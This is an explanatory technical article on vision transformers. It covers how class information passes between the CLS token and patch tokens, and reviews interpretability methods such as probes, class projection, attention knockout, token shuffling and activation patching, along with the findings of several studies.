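# How class and image-level information moves between the CLS token and patch tokens in vision transformers

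## What are the CLS token and the patch tokens, and by what routes can information pass between them?

A vision transformer is a neural network that takes in an image as small square patches and usually outputs the class of what the image shows. It keeps one vector for each patch, called a patch token, and updates these vectors many times. Most vision transformers also have a CLS token (short for "classification"), a vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. The network's final layer computes the class from it. Since about 2021, researchers have studied three questions that the architecture only partly settles: at what depth in the network the patch tokens come to hold information about the whole image, where they get it, and at what depth the CLS token takes it from them.

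### From an image to a row of tokens

The design comes from work on text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a machine-translation model whose tokens stand for words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) changed that model as little as possible and gave it pieces of images instead of words.

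An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into squares $P$ pixels wide, yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches therefore has 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens, or 197 tokens including CLS. With 32-pixel patches it has 49 patch tokens plus CLS. The largest of the original models used 14-pixel patches, which give 256 patch tokens plus CLS (*Scaling Vision Transformers*, 2021). The name ViT-B/16 means the Base size with 16-pixel patches. Base has 12 blocks (the repeated unit of the network) and vectors of 768 numbers, Large has 24 blocks and 1,024 numbers, and Huge has 32 blocks and 1,280 numbers.

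A 16-pixel patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix, the same for every patch, turns these values into the token's starting vector. Nothing in that vector tells the network where in the image the patch sat, so the network adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which differs from place to place. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left position embeddings out of a ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 61.4% on a test that fits a linear classifier to five labelled images per class. The full starting state is

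$$z_0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE\,] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th patch, $E$ the shared matrix and $E_{\text{pos}}$ the table of position embeddings.

The first entry, $x_{\text{class}}$, is the CLS token. It is a vector learned during training and fixed afterward, as is its position embedding. The CLS token's input state is therefore the same for every image, so any information it later holds about the image must come from the patch tokens.

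### What one block does

A block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network of two layers. In the equations of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, block $\ell$ of a model with $L$ blocks computes

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before the next layer uses it. Both lines end by adding the old state back in. Each layer therefore adds to a token's state rather than overwriting it, so the state at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, write the same equations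 token by token, which shows that each token has its own stream. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, trained models in which one block did not add the old state back in. When this was a middle block, performance dropped by 4%, and the states before and after it bore little resemblance to each other.

Attention works as follows. Learned matrices, again the same for all tokens, turn each token's state into three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The layer compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the results into weights:

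$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of a query, which is 64 in the Base model. The weights for token $i$ are positive and sum to one, so token $i$ receives a weighted average of the values of all tokens, including its own. The Base model runs twelve of these computations, called heads, in parallel, then concatenates each token's twelve results and multiplies them by one more matrix.

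That sum over $j$ is the only place in a block where one token's content enters another token's update. The MLP's output for token $i$ depends only on token $i$, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) writes as $[\text{FFN}(X)]_i = \text{FFN}(x_i)$, where FFN (feed-forward network) is another name for the MLP. Layer normalisation also rescales each token using only that token's own numbers.

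A layer that handles tokens one at a time can still affect the CLS token and the patch tokens differently. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured how closely the two kinds of token align in direction over 1,000 images. The normalisation just before attention reduced their similarity to about zero, or below zero in some models, even though it applies the same weights to both. This happens because their large values are in different dimensions, and the normalisation scales each dimension separately. The scaling changes what the attention layer then picks up, but it moves no information between tokens.

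### The routes

When token $i$ "attends to" token $j$, information moves from $j$ to $i$. In the table of weights $A$, rows are receivers and columns are senders.

With 197 tokens, each head in each block has 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights. Of these, 38,416 link patch tokens to patch tokens (196 of them link a patch token to itself). Another 196 carry information from patch tokens to the CLS token, 196 carry it from the CLS token to patch tokens, and one links the CLS token to itself. The exponential in the formula never gives exactly zero, so all these routes are open in every block, though a weight may be too small to matter. The routes are open regardless of distance in the image, so patches in opposite corners can exchange information in block 1. Vaswani and colleagues point out that a self-attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of steps, while a convolutional network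 needs a stack of layers to connect distant ones.

The number of links in a route is a poor measure of how much information passes along it. CLS-to-patch links make up only about half a percent of the total, but each patch token has one, so the CLS token can pass the same content to all of them.

Information can also pass through several tokens over successive blocks. For example, it can move from one patch token to the CLS token in block 4, then from the CLS token to a second patch token in block 5. It could also have reached the second patch token directly from the first. So if a patch token that covers only grass contains the information that the image includes a zebra, that information may have come directly from the zebra's patch tokens, through another patch token, or through the CLS token.

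The CLS token's starting state is the same for every image, so its query and value vectors in block 1 are too. Because all tokens in a block update at once, the CLS-to-patch links in block 1 can use only this constant value vector and cannot carry information about the image. Information can therefore pass directly between patch tokens from block 1, but through the CLS token only from block 2 at the earliest. The information the CLS token collects in block 1 varies between images only because the patch tokens' keys and values vary.

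A network can do without the CLS-to-patch route. In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) built a model called CaiT, in which the patch tokens pass through all the ordinary blocks before the CLS token is added. The CLS token then gathers information from the patch tokens, typically over two more blocks, while the patch tokens' states no longer change. The best CaiT model classified 86.5% of images correctly on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of a thousand classes, without extra training data. Unlike CaiT, an ordinary vision transformer is trained with the CLS-to-patch route open and may well have come to rely on it. Researchers can check this by cutting the links in a trained model.

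### How the class is read out

The readout is the step that turns the final token states into a prediction. In the original design, the classifier receives $y = \text{LN}(z_L^0)$, the normalised final state of the CLS token (token 0), and does not use the other 196 tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adopted this readout from text models to stay close to their design. A common alternative is mean pooling, also called global average pooling or GAP. Raghu and colleagues trained a version with no CLS token, in which the classifier receives the average of the final patch tokens. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists Swin Transformer and CPVT among the models that average, and CeiT and T2T-ViT among those that keep a class token.

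A third option is a learned attention pool, which combines the final patch tokens using weights that depend on the image. *Scaling Vision Transformers* tried it to save memory. Google's TPU chips pad the number of tokens to a multiple of 128, so adding a CLS token to 256 patch tokens can raise memory use by up to half. CaiT's last two blocks do much the same job as such a pool, with a CLS token collecting information from the patch tokens.

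Some models use more than one readout. *Multi-class Token Transformer for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022) makes one set of class predictions from several class tokens and another from the pooled patch tokens, then trains on the sum of the two losses (measures of error that training reduces). In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), which introduced the widely used DeiT models, Touvron, Cord and colleagues add a "distillation token" that learns to reproduce the label given by a second, already trained network. They also tried two ordinary class tokens with the same target, but the two converged to nearly the same vector and classification did not improve.

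None of these readouts is best in every setting. Mean pooling beat the CLS token on ImageNet in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* (2022), 80.0% to 78.2%, but the CLS token did better in the self-supervised setting of *Self-Organizing Visual Prototypes for Non-Parametric Representation Learning* (2025), 70.0 to 67.8. For anyone studying the tokens themselves, what the classification loss acts on is a bigger difference.

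| Readout | What the final classifier receives | Does the classification loss act on the final patch states? |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token | The CLS token's final state | No |
| Mean pooling | The average of the final patch states | Yes |
| Learned attention pool | A weighted combination of the final patch states | Yes |
| CLS token and pooled patch tokens | Both | Yes |

### Why the loss never acts on the final patch states under a CLS readout

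In a 12-block model with a CLS readout, patch tokens last affect the prediction through the keys and values they supply to the attention layer of block 12, which the model computes from their states after block 11. That layer updates all 197 tokens, but no information moves between tokens afterwards, because the MLP and the normalisation work on each token alone and the classifier takes only the CLS token. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) gives formulas in which a CLS readout needs only the CLS token's row of the last attention table, whereas mean pooling uses the outputs for all tokens.

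Everything else that block 12 does to the patch tokens leads nowhere. One could replace all 196 final patch states with zeros and the prediction would be exactly the same. Training adjusts a network by gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each quantity. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, and for every patch token $i$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_L^i} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z'^{\,i}_L} = 0, \qquad\text{while in general}\quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{L-1}^i} \neq 0.$$

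*All Tokens Matter* (2021) writes the usual classification loss as a function of only the final class token and the label. In a model trained this way, the final MLP can influence the classification by updating the CLS token, but its updates to the patch tokens have no effect. Vilas and colleagues say that, among their models, only the mean-pooled one has a final MLP that can influence the classification, which is correct only for the patch tokens.

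Training still shapes the final patch states, however. Most of their content comes from earlier blocks, where the loss affected it indirectly, through the information that later passed to the CLS token. The weights of block 12 were also trained to produce a good CLS token, and the model applies the same weights to the patch tokens. Class information in a final patch state may therefore be only a side effect of shared weights. The state after block 11 is a better place to look for information the model can use.

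Sharing weights between the CLS token and the patch tokens can hurt performance slightly. In their CaiT paper, Touvron and colleagues argue that the shared weights have two contradictory tasks, guiding attention among patches and summarising the image for the classifier. They report that inserting the CLS token later in the network improves performance. When Marouani and colleagues gave the two kinds of token separate normalisation weights in a large model, the average score for labelling image regions rose from 64.5 to 65.6, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. These results don't show what the tokens contain.

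All this holds for models trained with a loss on the CLS token alone, which according to Marouani and colleagues covers most pre-training methods. Masked autoencoders instead apply their loss to the patch tokens, and iBOT and DINOv2, two self-supervised methods, apply separate losses to both. Since the final patch states in those models have their own training target, a result about the last block of DeiT may not apply to them.

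We cannot tell from the equations at what depth the patch tokens carry image-level information, or at what depth the CLS token reads it. Image-level information is information about the whole image, such as its class or the number of objects in it. Each patch token may describe little beyond its own square until the end, with the CLS token assembling the class from these local descriptions. It is equally possible that the patch tokens hold the class several blocks before the CLS token takes it from them. Both accounts fit the architecture, so telling them apart requires measurements on trained networks.

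## How do researchers test what a token carries and what the model uses?

Most of the evidence comes from five methods. Per-token probes and class projection read a token's state while the network runs normally. Attention knockout, token shuffling and activation patching change something inside the network and measure the effect on its output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, call information decodable if a classifier can recover it from a token's state, and causal if changing that state changes the model's output. Information can be decodable without being causal if no later layer uses it. A network can also depend on a state from which a simple classifier recovers very little.

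### Per-token probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a trained network while keeping the network's weights fixed. A per-token probe predicts the image's class from the state of one token position after one block.

Raghu and colleagues used ten labelled images for each of ImageNet's thousand classes and ran all 10,000 through the network. For one position and one block, the resulting states form a matrix $X$ with 10,000 rows and, in a Base model, 768 columns. A second matrix $Y$ has a row for each image and a column for each class, with 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other 999. The probe is the matrix $W$ that minimises $\|XW - Y\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$, and a formula gives it directly:

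$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The probe is fitted by regularised least squares, where the term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights to keep the probe from overfitting the ten images per class. To classify a new image, the probe multiplies the token's state by $W$ and picks the class with the largest result. A ViT-B/32 has 49 patch positions and 12 blocks, so probing every patch token at every block requires 588 probes. Raghu and colleagues averaged the accuracy over positions at each depth.

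A probe that predicts the class from a token more accurately than chance (0.1%) shows that the token's state varies with the class, but not that the information came from other tokens. A patch of dry grass, for example, makes "zebra" more likely than "submarine" before any attention layer has run. Researchers therefore need a baseline, such as the same token in an earlier block or in a network with random weights. Huang and Chang avoid the problem by using artificial images in which every patch is either solid black or empty. An empty patch has the same pixels in every image, so if a probe can read the number of objects from its token, that information must have come from the rest of the image.

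What the probe has to predict also matters. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, trained probes to predict what each patch itself shows, such as ceiling or sky. High accuracy on that task is evidence that patch tokens carry local content, but a probe could achieve it even if the tokens carried nothing about the image as a whole.

A token may still carry information that a probe fails to find. A linear classifier can only weigh and add the numbers in a state, so it misses information that takes a more complicated calculation to extract. Ten images per class may also be too few to find a faint pattern.

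Successful probes pose a more serious problem, because the researcher trains the probe's weights and later layers of the network may not use the pattern it detects. For example, a probe may detect the class in the final patch states of a model that classifies from the CLS token alone, but the model doesn't use those states. Class information detected in earlier blocks may also go unused, and the probe's accuracy can't show whether it does.

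### Class projection and the identifiability score

Vilas and colleagues train nothing. They take the model's own final classifier, a matrix $E$ with one row per class, and apply it to a token's state after any block $b$:

$$p_i^b = E\,x_i^b$$

The result is a score for every class, as if the network had stopped at block $b$ and read its answer from token $i$. Vilas and colleagues then rank the classes from highest score to lowest and compute

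$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

with the rank counted from zero. This is the identifiability score. If the correct class comes first, its rank is 0 and the score is 1. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 classes rank above the correct one. The score is then 1 − 50/1000 = 0.95, although the top-ranked class is wrong. If this happened for every image, the average score would be 0.95 and the accuracy zero.

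A random ordering gives an average score of about 0.5, so that is the chance level. The average also hides how the ranks are spread. It can also be 0.95 when the correct class ranks first in 90% of images and halfway down the list in the other 10%, which gives an accuracy of 90%. *Lab Note* (2026), a write-up of experiments on five pretrained vision transformers, reports a much lower accuracy of about 10% for a similar score, measured on the CLS token at a middle layer of a ViT-B/16. Vilas and colleagues also report an identifiability rate, the share of tokens that score exactly 1. Chance on that measure is 0.1% for a thousand classes, so a reader who confuses the rate with the score will badly misjudge a result.

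Projection involves no training, so it can't pick up a pattern that the model's classifier would ignore. Vilas and colleagues count this as its main advantage over probes. Projection does measure agreement with the model's own class directions, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, it can find the class in the final patch states of a model that classifies from the CLS token, even though the model never uses those states.

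Projection also misses class information stored in a different format from the rows of $E$. A middle block might represent "zebra" by a pattern that looks nothing like the zebra row, which later blocks convert into one that does. A probe trained at that block would find the class, but projection would miss it. *Lab Note* found a gap between the two methods on CLS tokens and interprets it as a sign that the format changes with depth. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that projecting a language model's states onto its vocabulary only approximates what they encode, especially in early layers. A low projection score in an early block is therefore weak evidence that the class is absent.

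### Attention knockout

Only attention layers move information between tokens, so researchers can test a route by blocking attention between the tokens it connects. Geva and colleagues introduced this method, called attention knockout, to study how a language model completes a phrase such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the last word's attention to chosen earlier words and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Knockout tests where information travels, while shuffling and patching, described below, test the states that contain it.

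Researchers can block an attention link between two tokens either before or after the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. Vilas and colleagues describe setting the weights to zero after the softmax. Geva and colleagues set the score to minus infinity before it. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, the blocked link gets no weight, and the weights of the remaining links still sum to one.

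In a simplified example, a CLS token attends to itself and to two patch tokens, A and B. Each value vector is a single number: 1 for CLS, 6 for A and 2 for B. A researcher blocks the link from A to CLS.

| | Weight on CLS | Weight on A | Weight on B | Update to the CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knockout | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 3.0 + 0.6 = 3.8 |
| A's weight set to zero after the softmax | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
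| A's score set to minus infinity before the softmax | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.6 |

Zeroing the weight removes A's contribution and leaves the others as they were, so the weights sum to only 0.5 and the update shrinks. With minus infinity, the weights still sum to one, and CLS and B each count for twice as much as before. In general, if the blocked links held a share $a$ of the weight, then within one head

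$$\text{update}_{\text{before}} = \frac{\text{update}_{\text{after}}}{1-a}$$

where the subscripts say whether the block comes before or after the softmax. For a single head, the two updates differ only in length. But $a$ differs from head to head, so once the layer combines its heads the two versions can also point in different directions.

The choice hardly matters when $a$ is small, but it matters a great deal when a researcher cuts every patch token off from every other. Suppose a patch token in a ViT-B/32 spreads its attention evenly over all 50 tokens, with 0.02 on each. Cutting its links to the other 48 patch tokens leaves only itself and CLS. If the researcher zeroes the weights, the remaining two sum to 0.04, and the attention layer adds almost nothing to the patch token. If the researcher instead sets the scores to minus infinity before the softmax, the patch token and CLS get 0.5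 each, so an experiment meant only to isolate patch tokens from one another also makes the CLS token's contribution 25 times its normal size.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces a variant called value zeroing, which replaces the sender's value vector with zeros and leaves the attention scores and weights unchanged. It then measures how far the receiver's state after the block has moved, using cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors. The paper argues against deleting the token outright because that would change the queries and keys, and with them the whole pattern of attention. Geva and colleagues write that value zeroing has the same blocking effect as their knockout. Both methods block the same information, but value zeroing is equivalent to zeroing the attention weight after the softmax (a weight of 0.5 times a value of 0 equals a weight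 of 0 times a value of 6), so the update shrinks and no attention weight moves to other tokens. Value zeroing also measures the change in the receiver's state rather than in the final prediction. A large change shows that the sender contributed to that state, but the prediction may stay the same.

### Knockout at all blocks and in a window

Researchers can block attention between tokens at every layer or only at some. Wu and colleagues blocked attention to chosen image tokens at every layer of a language model that takes images as input. This kind of knockout tests whether the model needs that attention, but it can't show which layers use it because it blocks every layer at once.

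To find the layers where information moves between two sets of tokens, researchers block attention between them in a window of consecutive layers and slide that window through the network. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA, a model in which a vision transformer passes image tokens to a language model that answers questions. They blocked attention from the tokens on and around an object to the position where the answer appears. Blocking it at all layers cut performance to 67% of its normal level. Blocking it only in layers 1–10 did not reduce performance, while blocking it only in layers 15–24 cut performance to 82%, so most of the information that passes directly from the object tokens to the answer position seems to do so in the later layers.

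Blocking attention between two tokens in a single layer would time the transfer of information most precisely, but it often has no visible effect because the information can cross in other layers. If the link is blocked only in layer 4, the receiving token still holds what it received in layer 3 and can receive more in layer 5. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and to limit it they blocked nine layers at once in a 48-layer language model and five in a 28-layer one. They tried windows of 1 to 21 consecutive layers and mostly saw the same pattern, with larger drops for wider windows. The exception was a single-layer window in the 48-layer model, where blocking the words that state the relation ("is owned by") made no clear difference. In a vision transformer with 12 layers, a window of five covers almost half the network, so any claim about timing is coarse.

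### Token shuffling

Shuffling gives a token the wrong content but keeps every connection between tokens in place. *Lab Note* ran images in random batches of 128, stopped at one layer, and shuffled the CLS states within each batch. Each image then continued through the remaining layers with its own patch tokens and another image's CLS state. Repeating this at each layer gives a curve of final accuracy against the layer where the shuffle happened.

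If accuracy stays high after shuffling CLS tokens between images at a given depth, the model didn't need what each image's own CLS token held there, since the later layers could get the class from the patch tokens. The model may still normally use that information and merely have a backup. The shuffle also doesn't undo anything the CLS token passed to the patch tokens in earlier blocks.

Shuffling CLS tokens between images can lower accuracy because the model loses information about the right class or because the new token misleads it, as it usually carries evidence for a wrong class. Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone which of these caused the drop. The effect of the shuffle also depends on the number of classes. With a thousand classes, nearly every image gets a token from a different class. With ten, about one in ten images would get a token from its own class, so the shuffle would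 remove less class information.

Researchers first need to check which tokens the classifier uses. If it uses others besides the CLS token, accuracy can stay high no matter how badly the shuffle scrambles the CLS token. *Lab Note* switched off the other sources where it could. If the classifier uses only the CLS token, shuffling at the very end should reduce accuracy to chance, which is a useful check that the code works.

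### Activation patching

Activation patching also moves a state from one image to another, but the researcher picks the two images and predicts how the answer should change. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count objects, from one to ten. One of their pairs consists of an image with a square and a rectangle, and a copy without the rectangle. The model answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The procedure is then:

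1. Run the source image and store the state $h_{s,i}^{\ell}$ of token $i$ after block $\ell$.
2. Run the target image up to the same block.
3. Replace the target's state with the stored one: $h_{t,i}^{\ell} \leftarrow h_{s,i}^{\ell}$.
4. Let the remaining blocks run, and record the model's score for "2" minus its score for "1".
5. Repeat for every block, and with source and target exchanged.

If the difference moves toward the source image's answer, the state patched at that depth has a causal effect on the count. This shift is more specific evidence than a loss of accuracy, because any damage can make a model wrong but is much less likely to turn a 1 into a 2 and, in the reverse experiment, a 2 into a 1.

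Huang and Chang could choose which token to patch. Transplanting the rectangle's state adds an object to the target image. Transplanting the square's state should change nothing if that state describes only the square, because both images already contain it. If the model's count still changes to match the source image, the square's token must carry something that depends on the rest of the image. Patching can therefore test whether a token carries image-level information as well as whether the model uses it.

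Patching transfers a token's whole state, including everything in it that differs between the two images, so it doesn't identify which information affects the output. Huang and Chang note that patching alone can't distinguish a token that holds a reliable count from one that passes on some intermediate signal, so they also use probes. A null result doesn't rule out that the token matters, because several tokens may hold the same information and the unpatched ones can outweigh the patched one. The method also depends on well-matched image pairs. Removing a black rectangle from a blank grid changes one thing, but a photograph of a zebra and one of a horse also differ in background, light and pose, and patching transfers those differences too.

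### Unfamiliar states and other routes

All three interventions put the network into conditions that never arose in training, such as an attention layer whose weights sum to 0.04, or a zebra image's CLS token among a teapot image's patch tokens. Some of the resulting error may come from these unfamiliar conditions rather than from removing the information the researcher targeted.

Neo and colleagues tried to limit this problem in a related experiment that erased image tokens before they entered the language model. They replaced each erased token with the average token from 50,000 images, rather than with zeros, so that the replacement would have a normal size. For comparison, they also replaced random tokens. Replacing 40 random tokens made the model stop naming about 2% of the objects it had previously named, compared with 72% when they replaced about 33 tokens on and around the object.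 Replacement itself therefore did little damage. Perhaps no real image produces the average token, but a control like this is better evidence than an argument about how natural the replacement looks.

The opposite error arises when information takes another route. Neo and colleagues found no loss in performance when they blocked only the links from the object's tokens to the answer position in LLaVA's early layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked the links from the object's tokens to every token after the image, including the question's, and this hurt performance in the early to middle layers of LLaVA models. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but a likely explanation is that the question's tokens receive information about the object early and pass it on later. *What's in the Image?* (2024) tests for such indirect routes by blocking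 the links from image tokens to the question, to the generated answer, and to both at once.

Information can take more detours in a vision transformer than in these language models, where a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. Even if a researcher cuts all links between patch tokens, information can still pass between them through the CLS token. Such detours make a route or state look less important than it is. If the intervention makes the model malfunction, the route or state looks more important than it is. Researchers therefore need to compare a large drop in accuracy with a control that uses random tokens or links, and to check which other routes were open when accuracy doesn't drop.

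## At what depth do patch tokens begin to carry the image's class?

Two studies of ViT-B/32 networks that classify from the CLS token seem to reach opposite conclusions. Raghu and colleagues found that classification from single patch tokens is poor even in late blocks. Vilas and colleagues found that class information in patch tokens grew from the early blocks on, and that by the last block the correct class ranked first for most patch tokens. The studies differ in training data, method and criterion for success.

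### Probes of single patch tokens

Raghu and colleagues trained their ViT-B/32 on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million labelled images. Averaged over patch positions, their ten-image probes performed "very poorly". (The paper's appendix swaps the left and right panels of the plot, so anyone checking the result should go by the caption.)

The same kind of probe did well in the late layers of two other networks, a convolutional ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32 that averages its patch tokens. The ViT-B/32 is a useful control because it had the same size and training data as the CLS network. Ten images per class are evidently enough to find the class in a single token if it is encoded there in a simple form.

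Raghu and colleagues suggest that the patch tokens did poorly because each one still mainly described its own part of the image. As evidence, they compared tokens from the final block with the pixels of every input patch, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether images that are similar in one set of vectors are also similar in another. Tokens from the interior of the image matched their own patch best, while tokens at the edge also matched other edge patches.

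A patch token that closely matches its local patch can still carry class information. Its state has 768 numbers, enough to represent dry grass in some directions and "zebra" in others. CKA reduces the comparison to one number, which Raghu and colleagues list as a limitation, so it could easily miss a small amount of class information.

They also probed the average of the tokens in the same CLS network. Until the last several blocks, the average classified images about as well as the CLS token. After that, the average stopped improving and the CLS token did better. The class could therefore be decoded from all the tokens together at depths where single patch tokens carried little information about it.

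There are two ways this could happen. Each patch token may contain a weak trace of the class, buried under local detail. Write the state of token $i$ as $z_i = s + n_i$, where $s$ is a class signal common to all tokens and $n_i$ is local detail that varies from token to token with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average over $N$ tokens is

$$\bar z = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i,$$

and if the local details are independent, their standard deviation in the average is only $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With 49 patch tokens the noise shrinks by a factor of seven. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller.

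A successful probe of averaged patch tokens shows that the tokens jointly determine the class, but not that any one of them holds image-level information. Each token may encode only its own square of the image. If one encodes stripes, another a hoof and a third dry grass, their average can identify a zebra because it combines all three.

### Class projection of single patch tokens

Vilas and colleagues applied the model's own classifier to individual tokens. Their main models were trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then on the standard thousand classes. They tested five images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with object outlines.

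In all the models they tested, the average identifiability score of the patch tokens rose over the blocks, as did that of the CLS token. The scores of patch tokens also varied more than those of CLS tokens. By the last block, the correct class ranked first in well over half of the patch tokens:

| Model | Patch tokens in which the correct class ranks first | Images with at least one such token | The model's accuracy |
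|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |

The third column exceeds the fourth, so for some images that the model misclassifies, at least one patch token gives the correct class. Vilas and colleagues conclude that these tokens retain information about the correct class. The comparison favors the patch tokens, because an image has 49 or 196 of them and only one needs to be correct. If each token's prediction were random and independent, at least one would be correct in about 5% of images with 49 patches and 18% of images with 196. The observed figures are far higher, but they don't mean that the model could have picked out the correct token.

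To see which layers produce the rise, Vilas and colleagues counted the tokens for which the correct class scored higher in a layer's output than in its input. Attention layers raised the score more often than chance in at least part of the network. MLP layers raised it less often than chance in most blocks, with a peak near the second-to-last block. In ViT-B/32, the MLP layer of block 11 also had the most influence on which class ranked first, while the influence of attention peaked in block 12.

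The vectors that MLP layers add to a token often favour several related classes at once. One such vector in a late layer of ViT-B/32 most strongly promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. An update like this moves the correct class up the ranking together with related classes, so its rank can improve well before it comes first. "From early blocks" therefore refers to an improvement in rank, and doesn't mean that the correct class already ranks first for a patch token in block 3.

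### Patches on the object and patches in the background

Vilas and colleagues used the object outlines in ImageNet-S to separate patches on the object from patches in the background. The class became identifiable earlier and more strongly in object patches than in background patches. In the early and middle blocks, attention layers also strengthened the signal for the correct class more often in object tokens.

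The gap between background and object tokens mostly closed in the deep blocks, where both had high scores. A gap remained on the stricter measure of how often the correct class ranked first. In the last block of ViT-B/32, it did so in 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of background tokens. Vilas and colleagues suggest that background tokens may identify the class because attention brings in information from the object's patches, or because the classifier has learned what usually surrounds each class.

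*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) also finds that background tokens end up with class information, but with the order reversed. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet with labels, most of the patches whose features correlated most strongly with the CLS token were in the background, while object patches tended to correlate less. Masking the most correlated patches in the input image did not reduce accuracy, even when the mask covered more than half of the image, so the pixels in those patches mattered little. The paper concludes that information about the object had spread into the background.

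The two findings may be compatible. The CLS state contains more than the class, and projection measures only agreement with the class directions, so a token can resemble the CLS token without ranking the correct class first. The reversal is still a reason to treat similarity to the CLS token and class identifiability as separate properties.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing rank with accuracy. Identifiability scores can be high while accuracy is low, so an early rise in rank is compatible with poor probe accuracy at the same depth. This can't explain the disagreement at the last block, because the figures of 60.73% to 72.58% count only tokens in which the correct class ranks first and are therefore accuracies too.

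A weak probe is an unlikely explanation, even though a probe with 768 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 768,000 weights to set from only 10,000 images, while the model's own classifier learned from the full training set. Vilas and colleagues repeated the probes, with ten images per class, on every token position and layer of their own ViT-B/32, and in some inner layers the probes were more accurate than class projection. Raghu and colleagues' probes also worked on the mean-pooled network. Both results suggest that ten images per class are enough to find the class in a patch token.

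Training data is harder to rule out. Vilas and colleagues' main models were trained on the same thousand classes used in the test, whereas Raghu and colleagues' network was trained on JFT-300M, and only the probes introduced ImageNet's classes. Dataset size is probably not the problem, since Raghu and colleagues found that training larger models on JFT-300M rather than ImageNet alone improved probe accuracy in middle layers by 30 percentage points. Those probes used aggregated tokens, though, so they don't show what happens in individual tokens.

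The labels do seem to matter. Vilas and colleagues included a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a version of ImageNet-21k with better labels. In its last block, the correct class ranked first in 78.52% of patch tokens, compared with 67.04% in the ordinary ViT-B/16, although the two models' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. A direct test would probe the same network before and after training on ImageNet's thousand classes, which neither study did.

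Class information in the last block's patch tokens may be only a side effect of the weights they share with the CLS token. Consistent with this, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that classifying from a single patch token after the last layer was correct for 75.75% of images on average, and for 80.16% with the best patch position. The paper concludes that the last layer works much like average pooling and leaves all tokens with "roughly identical information".

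The final tokens in Vilas and colleagues' ViT-B/32 don't all hold the same information, since object and background tokens predict the class at different rates. Shared weights can't fully explain why patch tokens carry the class. Raghu and colleagues' network also applied the same weights to CLS and patch tokens, but its individual patch tokens classified images poorly.

Vilas and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 with an added module that aligns the states of all tokens with the classes. Its rate was 79.64%, about 13 percentage points above that of the ordinary model, so the ordinary model reached most of this level without any training aimed at its patch tokens. Shared weights would produce this result, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. A cleaner test would give the patch tokens their own weights in the last block and then apply the classifier to them.

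The most plausible explanation is that training on ImageNet's classes shapes the last block, and shared weights extend the effect to the patch tokens. This is an inference from separate experiments. Studies have directly compared the two methods on one network, but they have not separated the effects of training data and shared weights.

### Averaged patch tokens in CLIP

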